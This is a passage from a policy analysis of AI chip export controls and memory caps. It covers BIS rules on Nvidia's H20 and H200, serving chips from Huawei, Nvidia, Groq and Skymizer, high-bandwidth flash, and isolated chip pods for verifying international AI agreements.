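Total DRAM bandwidth counts every memory chip connected to the processor, inside or outside the package. It excludes memory that the processor reaches over its links to other devices, if the exporter has already counted that traffic as link bandwidth. Exporters must report the capacity of the memory in the package, and an independent American laboratory must confirm it, but BIS sets no maximum capacity. The rule therefore limits memory bandwidth, which mainly affects decode.

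So far the compute threshold has probably mattered more than the bandwidth limit. Nvidia's proposed B30A, a reduced version of its Blackwell chips, would exceed only the compute threshold. The Council on Foreign Relations says the H200 has 20% more memory bandwidth than the B30A, which puts the B30A at about 4,000 GB/s, well under the limit. But the Institute for Progress estimates that a Blackwell chip cut by half would have roughly 12 times the H20's compute, or a TPP of about 28,000. The bandwidth limit would matter more for newer designs, since four stacks of HBM4 at 2,000 GB/s each would exceed it.

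BIS also made it difficult for Nvidia to design another chip for China, as it did with the H800 and the H20. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if it was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The total compute of that model shipped to China also may not exceed half of what US customers have received. If Nvidia sold few H20s in the United States, the H20 would fail the second condition, while the far more powerful H200 passes.

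### The position in December 2026

The January thresholds are still in place, but few of the approved chips have reached China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. The records date from May and list the approved sales as not yet shipped, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

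Much of the restriction has since come from China. In August, ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s under Chinese import licenses. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company had to keep most of its allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. On November 17, Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

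Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. A BIS rule that took effect on November 19 requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, with no separate limit on memory.

That threshold has the same gap as the 2023 rule. It corresponds to about 760 H200s. A data center would need about 5,100 H20s to reach it, and together those would have 5.6 times the memory bandwidth of the 760 H200s. The H20s might not count at all, because the rule applies to chips in the controlled categories and Nvidia designed the H20 to fall outside them.

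### Whether to restrict chips for serving

Somala argued for restricting the H20 while Nvidia could still sell it freely in China, because serving had become a source of AI progress. Reasoning models improve their answers by generating more tokens, and developers can train the next model on the best ones. Agents and automated researchers also run for long periods. On this view, a country with plenty of decode capacity can develop better models as well as serve more users.

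In the INTELLECT-3 reinforcement learning run, 73% of the chips only generated text. A Chinese developer could have used H20s for that and saved its H800s for updating the weights. Export rules that restrict only compute would then miss much of the hardware used to improve a model.

Somala also argues for acting early. A chip too slow for frontier training can remain useful for serving for years, so a restriction has little effect until the existing stock wears out or becomes obsolete. Somala estimates that a chip one generation old delivers 60% to 70% of a current chip's inference performance. But if older chips serve well, and China already has large numbers of A100s, A800s and H800s, blocking the H20 will do less to reduce China's serving capacity.

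Another of Somala's calculations is weaker. Somala supposes that China has one-fifteenth as much hardware as the United States but can serve models 30 times as efficiently, and could therefore run twice as much inference. The efficiency figure is based on the cost of DeepSeek's R1 relative to OpenAI's o1. But DeepSeek publishes its models and many of its methods, so American companies can make the same savings.

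The better technical reply is that limits on memory bandwidth restrict serving less when models are designed to keep caches small and do more arithmetic on each byte, as DeepSeek's are. Such designs also make the H20 somewhat less valuable. If a regulator sets a bandwidth threshold for today's models, compute may again determine how much the next ones cost to serve.

Officials who favor sales make an economic case. When BIS announced the January rule, its under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, said that selling H200s under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Sales might also take customers and revenue away from Huawei. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) argues that China cannot make enough chips to meet domestic demand, so imports would add to its computing power without displacing Huawei's products. It also points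 out that chips made for China compete with newer American chips for the same scarce HBM. Beijing's import restrictions support the prediction that China would protect its chipmakers whatever Washington decided.

Both sides of this debate accept that memory makes an older or slower chip useful for serving. The Institute for Progress estimates that, per dollar, an H200 provides about as much memory bandwidth as the newer B300 but only 70% as much 8-bit compute. Advocates of tighter controls wanted memory limits because compute limits had left serving largely untouched, which is a poor precedent for using a memory cap to slow training while sparing the services people already use.

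## Chips designed for serving, with and without high-bandwidth memory

A memory cap works as intended only if a chip with little HBM can serve models well but trains them badly. Several companies now design chips mainly for serving, and their designs show whether such a chip makes sense. In chips for decode, engineers mostly cut compute rather than memory. When they do save on HBM, they often do so in chips for prefill, the part of serving that most resembles training.

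### Compute per byte and per gigabyte

Yuan and Long compare chips by two ratios. The first, also used in the H20 comparison, is the number of operations per byte needed to keep the processor busy. The second is compute divided by memory capacity, which shows how much compute a buyer must buy with each gigabyte. Decode does little arithmetic on a lot of data, so both ratios should be low for a chip built for it.

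| Chip | Memory | 8-bit operations per byte read | Trillion 16-bit operations per second per GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB HBM | 591 | 12.4 |
| H200 | 141 GB HBM | 412 | 7.0 |
| B200 | 180 GB HBM | 584 | 12.5 |
| Groq's original chip | 0.23 GB SRAM | 9 | 817 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB SRAM | 6 | 2,841 |
| Skymizer HTX-301, four-chip card | 128 GB DDR5 | 36 (16-bit) | 0.12 |
| Skymizer HTX-301, eight-chip card | 512 GB DDR5 | 36 (16-bit) | 0.06 |

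The H100's first figure is for 8-bit arithmetic, so it is twice the 295 calculated earlier for 16-bit. Skymizer publishes only a 16-bit rate. When both are measured at 16 bits, the H100 needs about 8 times as many operations per byte as the Skymizer cards, rather than the 16 times given by its 8-bit figure.

Yuan works for the company ByteFuture, and the July 2026 paper promotes Skymizer's cards. Yuan and Long thank two Skymizer executives for help with the cards' configurations, prices and capabilities. The GPU ratios follow from published specifications, so any bias is more likely to affect the estimates of the cards' cost and speed.

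Groq and Cerebras keep data in SRAM on the processor. Their chips read it extremely fast but hold very little, so an operator would need about 1,700 of Groq's original chips, or nine Cerebras wafers, to hold a 4-bit copy of DeepSeek-R1. Skymizer instead uses a lot of slow, ordinary DRAM. A server with four of its smaller cards costs about $28,000, holds the same model and gives two users 20 tokens per second each.

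By Yuan and Long's estimates, a million output tokens cost $12 on the Skymizer server, $21 on a server with eight H100s and $0.26 on a cluster of 96 H100s. A small operator could therefore save money by serving R1 without any HBM, but a large provider that had to switch from such a cluster to Skymizer servers would pay about 46 times as much for decode. Prefill would also be slow, taking at least 13 seconds for a 10,000-token prompt, and Yuan and Long suggest leaving that phase to a GPU.

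The cards would be poor for training because, like Nvidia's H20, they have too little compute, not because they lack memory. To match the useful compute of the 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek-V3, a developer would need about 47,000 four-chip cards running at their peak. Those cards would cost about $330 million, compared with about $90 million for 2,048 H100s at Yuan and Long's server price. Their combined memory could hold the training state more than 600 times over.

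### Separate chips for prefill and decode

In *SPAD*, Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2025) designed one chip for each phase of serving, prefill and decode, and simulated both against a model of the H100. Their main test used BLOOM-176B, a dense model with 16-bit weights, split across eight chips. Halving the H100's compute lengthened each decode step by only 22%, and cutting its memory bandwidth by 40% lengthened prefill by 17%. They therefore reduced the compute in the decode chip and removed expensive memory from the prefill chip.

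| | Decode chip | Prefill chip | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 80 GB HBM3 | 64 GB GDDR7 | 80 GB HBM3 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 2.05 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| Trillion 16-bit operations per second | 540 | 1,920 | 990 |
| Decode speed relative to H100 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Prefill speed relative to H100 | 0.69 | 1.08 | 1 |
| Hardware cost relative to H100 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 1 |

The decode chip has 36% less silicon than the H100 and draws 28% less power, but it costs only 12% less because HBM accounts for most of the cost. The prefill chip uses GDDR7, the memory in gaming cards, which Zhang and colleagues price at a third of HBM's cost per gigabyte.

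A 40 GB cap on HBM would ban the decode chip and allow the prefill chip, which has nearly twice the H100's 16-bit compute. A cluster of 2,048 prefill chips would have 131 TB of memory, 14 times DeepSeek-V3's training state. Zhang and colleagues did not simulate training, and the prefill chip is slower than an H100 at operations other than matrix multiplication. Still, a cap that counted only HBM would encourage manufacturers to build training chips with GDDR7. To prevent that, a regulator would have to count every kind of memory attached to the processor.

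By hardware cost alone, the prefill chip even delivers more decode speed per dollar than the decode chip. That comparison assumes equal batch sizes, but the decode chip can serve more users at once because it has more room for caches. BLOOM's weights take 44 GB on each of the eight chips, which leaves 20 GB for caches on a prefill chip and 36 GB on a decode chip. The cost estimates also exclude packaging, which is more complicated for HBM.

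The amount of HBM a service needs depends on its traffic. For a code completion service with a median prompt of 1,500 tokens and a median answer of 13, the cheapest cluster had 18 prefill servers and 7 decode servers. For a chatbot with a median prompt of 1,020 tokens and a median answer of 129, the cheapest cluster had 8 prefill servers and 17 decode servers. Compared with the cheapest clusters built from H100s, these mixed clusters cost 41% less for code completion and 19% less for the chatbot.

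### Huawei's Ascend 950PR and 950DT

Huawei has put a similar division into production. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a Huawei keynote (Xu, 2025), introduced the Ascend 950PR for prefill and recommendation systems and the Ascend 950DT for decode and training. Both use the same processor die, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* lists memory and launch date as the only differences. For each chip, the table uses the fastest version listed in *Ascend 910*, a reference page on Huawei's accelerators.

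| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Intended work | Prefill and recommendation | Decode and training |
| HBM capacity | 128 GB | 144 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| Trillion 8-bit operations per second | 919 | 1,034 |
| 8-bit operations per byte read | 574 | 259 |
| Trillion 16-bit operations per second per GB | 3.8 | 3.8 |

The two chips have the same compute per gigabyte and differ mainly in bandwidth. Huawei also lists a 950DT with 96 GB of memory and the same 4 TB/s of bandwidth. A 100 GB memory cap would therefore allow a chip meant for training and ban the one meant for prefill.

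Xu groups decode with training because both need high bandwidth, from memory and between chips. Ma and Patterson instead liken training to prefill. Both groupings have some basis, because training combines large matrix multiplications, which need compute, with steps such as normalization and the optimizer update, which need bandwidth. Huawei may also have wanted one premium chip to sell for both decode and training. Either way, Huawei does not treat low-cost memory as a feature of serving chips in general.

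Both chips had reached customers by late 2026. TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM* (2026) reports that the 950PR went on sale in March in the Atlas 350 card. The first 950DT cluster, meant for foreign customers, started work in China in November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). Huawei's cloud division began renting out Ascend 950 clusters in China on September 30 and abroad on November 30. Huawei advertises that these clusters can sustain a training run for 40 days, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reports that the next chip for decode and training, the 960DT, is due in early 2027 with 288 GB of memory at 9.6 TB/s.

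### Nvidia's serving chips and SRAM machines

In 2025 Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, a prefill chip without HBM. SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* lists it with 128 GB of GDDR7, 2 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 20 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, which is 60% of the rate of Nvidia's main Rubin GPU. The chip would be another candidate for training under a cap that counted only HBM.

Nvidia has not brought the Rubin CPX to market. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026) reported that the chip was missing from the company's March presentation. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap, Replaced by Groq LPUs* reported a later explanation from Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice president, that Nvidia had postponed the chip but kept the idea. An anonymous summary, *Nvidia Reportedly Restarts and Redesigns Rubin CPX GPU for AI Prefill*, describes a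 new version with 168 GB of HBM4, due in early 2027. If that is accurate, Nvidia now wants HBM even for prefill.

Nvidia turned to SRAM for decode. It licensed Groq's technology in a $20 billion deal in December 2025, and its Groq 3 LPX rack entered full production in August 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production*). Nvidia lists 256 chips per rack, each with 0.5 GB of SRAM and 150 TB/s of bandwidth. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* lists each chip's compute as 1.2 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, so 8 operations per byte read are enough to use its full compute. Nvidia reports that the system generated a median of 3,431 tokens per second in a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, with a 31-billion-parameter model and 100,000 tokens of context.

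The Groq chips work alongside GPUs that have HBM. *Nvidia Inference* (2026) explains how the two can split the work of each model layer during decode. The GPUs handle attention, which has to read the growing KV cache, and the Groq chips handle the feed-forward networks, which need only the current tokens and fixed weights. A rack of Groq chips has only 128 GB of SRAM, so the 4-bit version of DeepSeek-R1, which takes about 400 GB, would fill more than three racks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, plans to use about a quarter of the data-center space meant for coding applications for Groq chips and the rest for the newest GPUs, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达高管称Groq机架已全面量产 AI推理“低延迟”大战升温* (2026).

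Cerebras, the other main maker of SRAM machines, recently went public. It powers an OpenAI service with a promised speed of 750 tokens per second, and AMD plans to combine Cerebras chips with its own GPU racks. Ma and Patterson note that language models soon outgrew on-chip SRAM and that both Groq and Cerebras had to add external DRAM.

The next table applies a 40 GB cap on HBM to each design. The cap would allow several serving chips, but also the prefill chip with the most potential for training.

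| Chip | Main use | Memory per chip | Allowed under a 40 GB HBM cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Prefill | 112 or 128 GB low-cost HBM | No |
| Ascend 950DT | Decode and training | 96 or 144 GB HBM | No |
| Rubin CPX, as announced | Prefill | 128 GB GDDR7 | Yes |
| Groq 3 | Part of decode | 0.5 GB SRAM | Yes, but not the GPUs it works with |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | Fast serving | 44 GB SRAM | Yes |
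| Skymizer HTX-301 | Decode for a few users | 32 or 64 GB DDR5 | Yes |

Manufacturers have reason to look for alternatives to HBM even without a cap. Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency forecast that the HBM shortage will last until at least the end of 2027.

### High-bandwidth flash and fixed weights

High-bandwidth flash (HBF) is a proposed memory that stacks flash dies the way HBM stacks DRAM dies. SanDisk proposed it, and SK Hynix later joined its development. Ma and Patterson give rough figures for one stack of each:

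| | HBF | HBM4 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 512 GB | 48 GB |
| Read bandwidth | 1,638 GB/s | 1,638 GB/s |
| Power | Under 80 W | 40 W |
| Delay before a read | Microseconds | 10–100 nanoseconds |
| Bytes per read | 4,096 | 32 |
| Write endurance | Low | High |
| Stacks needed for DeepSeek-V3's 8-bit weights | 2 | 14 |

High-bandwidth flash (HBF) holds about ten times as much data as HBM, but repeated writing wears out flash cells. Ma and Patterson therefore recommend HBF for data that seldom changes, such as the weights of a finished model or a large library of documents. They rule it out for KV caches, which change with every token, so a chip with HBF would still need some DRAM. Training would also write to memory constantly, because every update changes the weights and optimizer states.

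High-bandwidth flash (HBF) adds capacity without adding bandwidth. For a single user, DeepSeek-V3 reads 37 GB of weights per token, which two HBF stacks could supply in about 11 milliseconds. A large batch uses nearly all the experts, and reading all 671 GB would take about 0.2 seconds, limiting each user to about five tokens per second. A large provider would need more stacks to get enough bandwidth, so HBF would help small operators most.

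A manufacturer could go further and build a model's weights permanently into a chip's circuits. The chip would need memory only for caches and other temporary data, and nobody could use it to train those weights. But the operator would have to replace the chip to run a different model, which is a serious drawback while developers release better models every few months.

### Limiting rewriting instead of size

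These designs suggest a different kind of rule, which would limit the amount of memory that operators can rewrite freely but allow any amount that they can rewrite only occasionally. The rule is appealing because training and serving differ far more in how often they change the weights than in how many bytes they store. It is an extrapolation from the engineering, and Ma and Patterson do not discuss regulation.

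| Use of the weights | Time between changes | Changes in 54 days |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3's main training phase | About 20 seconds | About 230,000 |
| Generating attempts for INTELLECT-3 | About 25 minutes | About 3,100 |
| A public service that updates its model weekly | One week | 8 |

Training changes the weights about 30,000 times as often as the weekly service does, but needs only 6 to 40 times as many bytes per parameter.

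KV caches are the main difficulty. In DeepSeek's production system, each chip held about 31 GB of active caches. The training state, divided evenly, took 4.6 GB per chip, and the tightest training layout considered earlier needed roughly 14 to 19 GB with activations and buffers included. A limit on freely rewritable memory would therefore restrict DeepSeek-V3's serving before it restricted its training.

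Newer models could reverse that. With caches as small as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's, the same conversations would need only 0.4 GB per chip, or about 4.4 GB with the 4 GB of buffers assumed for V3. If the weights were stored in flash, an operator could serve such a model with 5 GB of rewritable memory per chip. None of the training layouts considered earlier would fit in 5 GB without more chips or more offloading, so the rule could limit training but not serving, which an ordinary HBM cap does not do.

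Low write endurance alone would not prevent training on flash. Maurya and colleagues have already trained with optimizer states on flash drives. DeepSeek-V3's weights and optimizer states, without the gradients, take 3.3 GB per chip, so a 512 GB stack could hold over 150 versions before reusing any cell. The whole training run would rewrite each cell about 1,500 times. If cells failed after 100 rewrites, a stack used for serving could take weekly model updates for nearly two years, while a training run would wear out about 15 stacks per chip. But manufacturers would have to keep endurance that low on purpose, and Ma and Patterson want researchers to reduce the limitations of high-bandwidth flash.

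Model updates create a second gap in the rule. An operator could keep the main weights in flash and a low-rank adapter in DRAM, then train the adapter with reinforcement learning without rewriting the flash. An adapter with 1% as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3 would need about 94 GB of extra training state, or 0.65 GB per chip across 144 chips. A chip with fixed weights could also generate attempts for reinforcement learning if it had room for an adapter. The rule might hinder pretraining, but it would do little to stop developers from improving models they already have.

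The rule would also have to cover DRAM outside the chip. According to *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX*, one Groq rack has 12 TB of DDR5, more than the 9.4 TB of DeepSeek-V3's whole training state. Nvidia built the rack for decode, and adapting it for training might be impractical, though not for lack of memory capacity. With ordinary GPUs, a developer could update the optimizer states in host memory. Limiting host memory as well would again affect the idle caches that operators keep there.

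## Memory caps on isolated groups of chips in an AI agreement

A cap on each chip's memory is weak mainly because developers can pool the memory of many chips. An international agreement could limit this pooling by allowing companies to serve models only in pods, groups of accelerators with fast links to each other and slow links to everything else. Adding chips would then do much less to get around a cap on the pod's total memory. A memory cap works best in this setting, but the slow links and the pod's limited compute already hinder large training runs more than the cap does.

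### Fixed sets

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suggested isolating groups of chips in October 2023, in the same rule that left the H20 unrestricted. BIS asked the public for technical ways to make chips unsuitable for training large models, so that it could exempt them from the license requirement. Its example was a set of up to 256 accelerators that could exchange no more than 1 GB/s with anything outside the set in at least one direction. BIS expected such a set to allow training at a small or medium scale. The example did not limit memory.

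Kulp and colleagues named this arrangement a "fixed set" in a 2024 report for the research organization RAND. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how the manufacturer authorizes each chip to communicate at high speed only with the other chips in its pod. The chips stop working if they detect altered firmware or an extra chip. Chips in large clusters fail regularly, and repairs are awkward because a replacement looks like an unauthorized addition. An alternative is a cap on the number of chips that can connect, which a regulator could raise or lower later.

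Isolating a group of chips restricts training more than serving because training requires copies of a model to exchange much more data. In ordinary training, the copies share their gradients after every batch. In serving, each copy works independently, so only prompts and answers need to enter or leave the group. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) give the example of 128 chips with an external link fast enough for text but too slow for gradients. They expect that building such a group would take only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see the operator's code.

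### The July 2026 prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) built a small version in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. They connected two servers, each with two 80 GB A100s, and measured the traffic between them. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how governments could verify AI agreements, supervised the work.

| Workload | Traffic between servers |
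|---|---|
| Ordinary training | About 1 GB/s on average in one comparison, 2–3 GB/s in another |
| Low-communication training | Bursts of 0.15–0.2 GB/s |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 0.7 MB/s |
| Text generation | About 10 kB/s on average |

Training used about 100,000 times as much bandwidth as text generation. Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that a hard limit of 1 MB/s would keep the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. Loading a model onto the servers also exceeded the limit, so operators would need an exception. One option is to load weights only from a server that inspectors trust, after a check that the agreement allows those weights.

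The low-communication test used DiLoCo, a method in which servers train separately and only occasionally combine their results. In this test they did so every 500 steps, which cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The monitor still detected the bursts, but a hard limit on bandwidth would do less to stop this kind of training. At 1 MB/s, 10 TB takes nearly four months to send and 100 GB takes 28 hours.

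The prototype is easy to cheat because its monitoring software runs on the operator's own machines. Amodo, an engineering firm, has separately prototyped a limiter that runs on dedicated network hardware. The tests also used models small enough to fit on one or two GPUs. For DeepSeek-R1, Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that training would need more than 100 GB/s, while 72 chips generating 10,000 tokens per second each would send out about 1.4 MB/s of text. That exceeds 1 MB/s, so the limit would have to rise with the size of the pod.

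### No proposal includes a memory limit

No published proposal appears to combine isolated groups of chips with a cap on memory. Ansari (2026) reviewed the literature in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and sorted it into 20 mechanisms, including networking restrictions, licensing and off-switches, but none of the 20 limits memory capacity. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, suggests selling chips in fixed sets to make them less useful to prohibited buyers.

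*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) comes closest to examining a memory limit, but it limits the small cache on the processor, not HBM. In simulations of an A100, cutting this cache to one-eighth of its capacity slowed a typical prefill operation by 80% and a decode operation by only 3%. Training resembles prefill, so it might also slow down, but the simulations covered only inference.

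### A pod of 16 chips

A pod of two servers with eight chips each and 96 GB of HBM per chip has 1.5 TB of HBM. DeepSeek-V3's 8-bit weights take 0.67 TB, which leaves about 0.8 TB for KV caches after allowing for buffers. That is enough for about 2,800 conversations of 4,096 tokens, or 350 of 32,768 tokens.

At 12 bytes per parameter, the same 1.5 TB can hold the training state of a model with at most about 125 billion parameters, and fewer once activations are stored there too. The pod can therefore serve a model more than five times as large as any it can train in HBM. Unlike chips in an ordinary data center, these chips cannot use the memory of thousands of others.

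But the pod's HBM is only part of its memory. The table shows how much larger a model the pod could hold if developers offloaded the training state.

| Memory in the pod | Total | Largest model at 12 bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| HBM only | 1.5 TB | 125 billion parameters |
| HBM and 2 TB of host memory per server | 5.5 TB | 460 billion |
| HBM and 4 TB of host memory per server | 9.5 TB | 790 billion |
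| The same, with 10 TB of flash per server | 29.5 TB | 2.5 trillion |

The training state of DeepSeek-V3 fits if each server has 4 TB of host memory, which is within the normal range. Offloading would not slow the run much. DeepSeek updated the weights after about every 64 million tokens, which 16 chips would need 36 minutes to process. At the speed Maurya and colleagues measured, the two servers' CPUs could update all 671 billion parameters in about 42 seconds.

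The real obstacle is the number of updates. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took

6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

If each chip peaks at 10¹⁵ operations per second and training reaches 40% of that, a pod of 16 chips does 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. A training run of 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations would take it about 16 years. Unlimited memory would not shorten this, so a memory cap is hardly needed to prevent such a run.

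In one year, the pod could do about 2 × 10²³ operations, or 6% of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. That is enough to train a dense model of 40 billion parameters on 840 billion tokens. The model's training state would take 0.48 TB, so a cap low enough to block this training would also leave too little memory for DeepSeek-V3's 8-bit weights.

Memory matters more for sparse models. With DeepSeek-V3's ratios of total to active parameters and of tokens to parameters, a year of compute would be enough to train a model of about 166 billion parameters, whose training state would take 2 TB. If the developer had no host memory to use, the HBM limit would reduce the largest such model to about 125 billion parameters.

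### Larger pods

A pod of 16 chips is safe partly because it is small, but small pods are less efficient for serving. LMSYS's units of 72 chips produced 5.2 times as much output per chip as its units of 16. DeepSeek's system sends caches from 32 prefill chips to 144 decode chips. A 5,000-token cache is about 350 MB and would take about six minutes to cross a 1 MB/s link, so the prefill and decode chips would have to be in the same pod.

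In the MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya therefore suggests drawing the boundary around pods of a few hundred accelerators. Such a pod has far more compute for training. The next table shows how long it would take to repeat DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, first at the speed assumed above and then at the 1,048 trillion operations per second that Nvidia measured on GB200s.

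| Chips in pod | HBM at 96 GB per chip | Time at 400 trillion operations per second | Time at GB200 speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.5 TB | 16 years | 6 years |
| 72 | 6.9 TB | 3.6 years | 1.4 years |
| 128 | 12 TB | 2 years | 9 months |
| 256 | 25 TB | 1 year | 5 months |

Even when isolated, a set of chips the size of the one in BIS's example could therefore train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in five months to a year. Its 25 TB of HBM can easily hold the training state, and it would not need to send any gradients outside.

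A memory cap could be useful in a pod this large. Under a 40 GB cap, DeepSeek's 176 chips would have 7 TB of HBM, less than the 8.1 TB that DeepSeek-V3's training state needs at 12 bytes per parameter. The earlier estimates suggest that DeepSeek could still serve the model under that cap at almost no extra cost by compressing the weights and caches. But the 9-byte recipe of Schultheis and Alistarh needs only 6 TB, which would fit under the cap. And if each of the 22 servers had 2 TB of host memory, the pod would have another 44 TB that an HBM cap doesn't cover.

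### Training across several pods

Developers could also try to train one model across many pods. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the long-term value of fixed sets increasingly questionable because distributed training is improving quickly. It recommends using them only alongside measures that track or limit total compute. Ansari points out that startups have pretrained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and that nobody has published a quantitative analysis of which bandwidth limits would stop frontier training.

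A rough calculation for DeepSeek-V3 shows how a memory cap could help. Suppose a developer has 128 of the 16-chip pods, or 2,048 chips, the number DeepSeek used.

If each pod has enough host memory for the whole training state, the pods can train separately and combine their weights from time to time. A 16-bit copy of the weights is 1.3 TB. Sending it over BIS's 1 GB/s link takes 22 minutes, so the pods could combine weights about every 70 steps, more often than in the DiLoCo test. Over a 1 MB/s link, sending it takes 16 days, so the pods could combine weights only about every 70,000 steps. There is no evidence that training would still work if the pods combined weights so rarely.

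If each pod has only 1.5 TB of memory of any kind, about seven pods have to share one copy of the training state. Each pod then handles a few layers, and every token's data has to cross the slow links between pods. Each token requires sending 14 KB of data forward to the next pod and 14 KB of gradients back. A 1 GB/s link allows about 35,000 tokens per second for each group of seven pods, or 630,000 for all the groups together. DeepSeek's cluster processed 3.2 million per second, so training would take about five times as long. Sending 8-bit numbers would roughly halve the delay.

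With a 1 GB/s link, a strict limit on all the memory in a pod could make training several times as expensive while barely affecting serving. This limit is more selective than any of the per-chip caps, but nobody has tested it, and it works only if it counts host memory and flash as well as HBM. At 1 MB/s, the link is slow enough to limit training without a memory cap.

If the link between pods is slow, the memory cap must also be high enough for a served model to fit inside one pod. Splitting DeepSeek-V3 between two pods would mean sending the same 14 KB across the link for every generated token, so a 1 MB/s link would allow only about 70 tokens per second for all users combined.

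Any of these limits could fail if someone tampered with the hardware. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could carry averaged gradients between pods. The attacker would not have to break the protection on every chip.

### Improving a model inside one pod

Pretraining is the most demanding kind of training, and a pod that can't pretrain a frontier model can still improve one. Training an adapter with 1% as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3 takes about 765 GB of memory, including the model's frozen weights. The 16-chip pod has twice that in HBM alone.

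The pod also has enough compute for a substantial amount of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from 5.3 million attempts. If each attempt had 10,000 tokens and the pod generated 540 tokens per second per chip, as LMSYS's 16-chip baseline did, generating all the attempts would take 71 days. Training an adapter on them would take another 14. If an adapter works as well as Thinking Machines predicts, one pod could therefore do in about 12 weeks roughly what DeepSeek did to turn a base model into a reasoning model. A memory cap low enough to prevent this would also prevent the pod from serving the model.

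Several pods could work together. At 2 bytes per token, each pod would send its attempts at about 17 kB/s, close to the traffic of ordinary text generation in the prototype. The updated adapter would be about 13 GB and take nearly four hours to send at 1 MB/s, but developers could use a smaller one. For example, a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1 8B is 6 MB. Forward-only training could need even less bandwidth, because pods can exchange random seeds and scores instead of weights.

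Sarbakysh and Moskvin recognize that reinforcement learning and adapters may make bandwidth limits ineffective, but leave the question to future work. Scher and Thiergart also focus on pretraining but say that future agreements may have to cover post-training and inference. In either case, inspectors would have to know what the chips are computing, because they could not tell from a pod's bandwidth or memory whether it is improving a model or answering users.

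### Larger served models raise the cap

The cap in the 16-chip example suits DeepSeek-V3. Larger models need more memory to serve, so as companies develop them, a regulator who wants to keep serving unrestricted will have to raise the cap. The table sets aside 0.8 TB for caches and shows how large a model the pod could then train in the same memory.

| Model served | Weights | Memory needed in the pod | Largest model it could train |
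|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 8-bit | 0.67 TB | 1.5 TB | 125 billion parameters |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, mostly 4-bit | At least 0.8 TB | 1.6 TB | 130 billion |
| 5 trillion parameters, 4-bit | 2.5 TB | 3.3 TB | 275 billion |
| 10 trillion parameters, 4-bit | 5 TB | 5.8 TB | 480 billion |

A pod with enough memory to serve a 4-bit model of about 15 trillion parameters could also hold DeepSeek-V3's whole training state. The pod still could not train a model as large as the ones it serves, so the cap might keep developers from training current frontier models. But it would no longer keep them from training models that were at the frontier a few years earlier, whose capabilities may be the ones the agreement was meant to limit.

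A regulator could refuse to raise the cap, which would eventually limit the size of the models that companies can serve. For example, the weights of a 3-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits would fill 1.5 TB and leave no room for caches. Limiting model size may be a goal in its own right, but it is a different goal from sparing existing services.

### What inspectors would have to count

To verify a cap on HBM alone, inspectors could identify the chips, count them and look up their published capacity. Scher and Thiergart suggest inspections and security cameras to ensure declared chips stay in their data centers. Ansari rates physical inspection as ready to use now, but notes that it takes a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

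A cap that covers everything useful for training is harder to check.

| Memory | Typical amount in the 16-chip pod | Difficulty for inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 1.5 TB | Small, because it is sealed in the chip's package |
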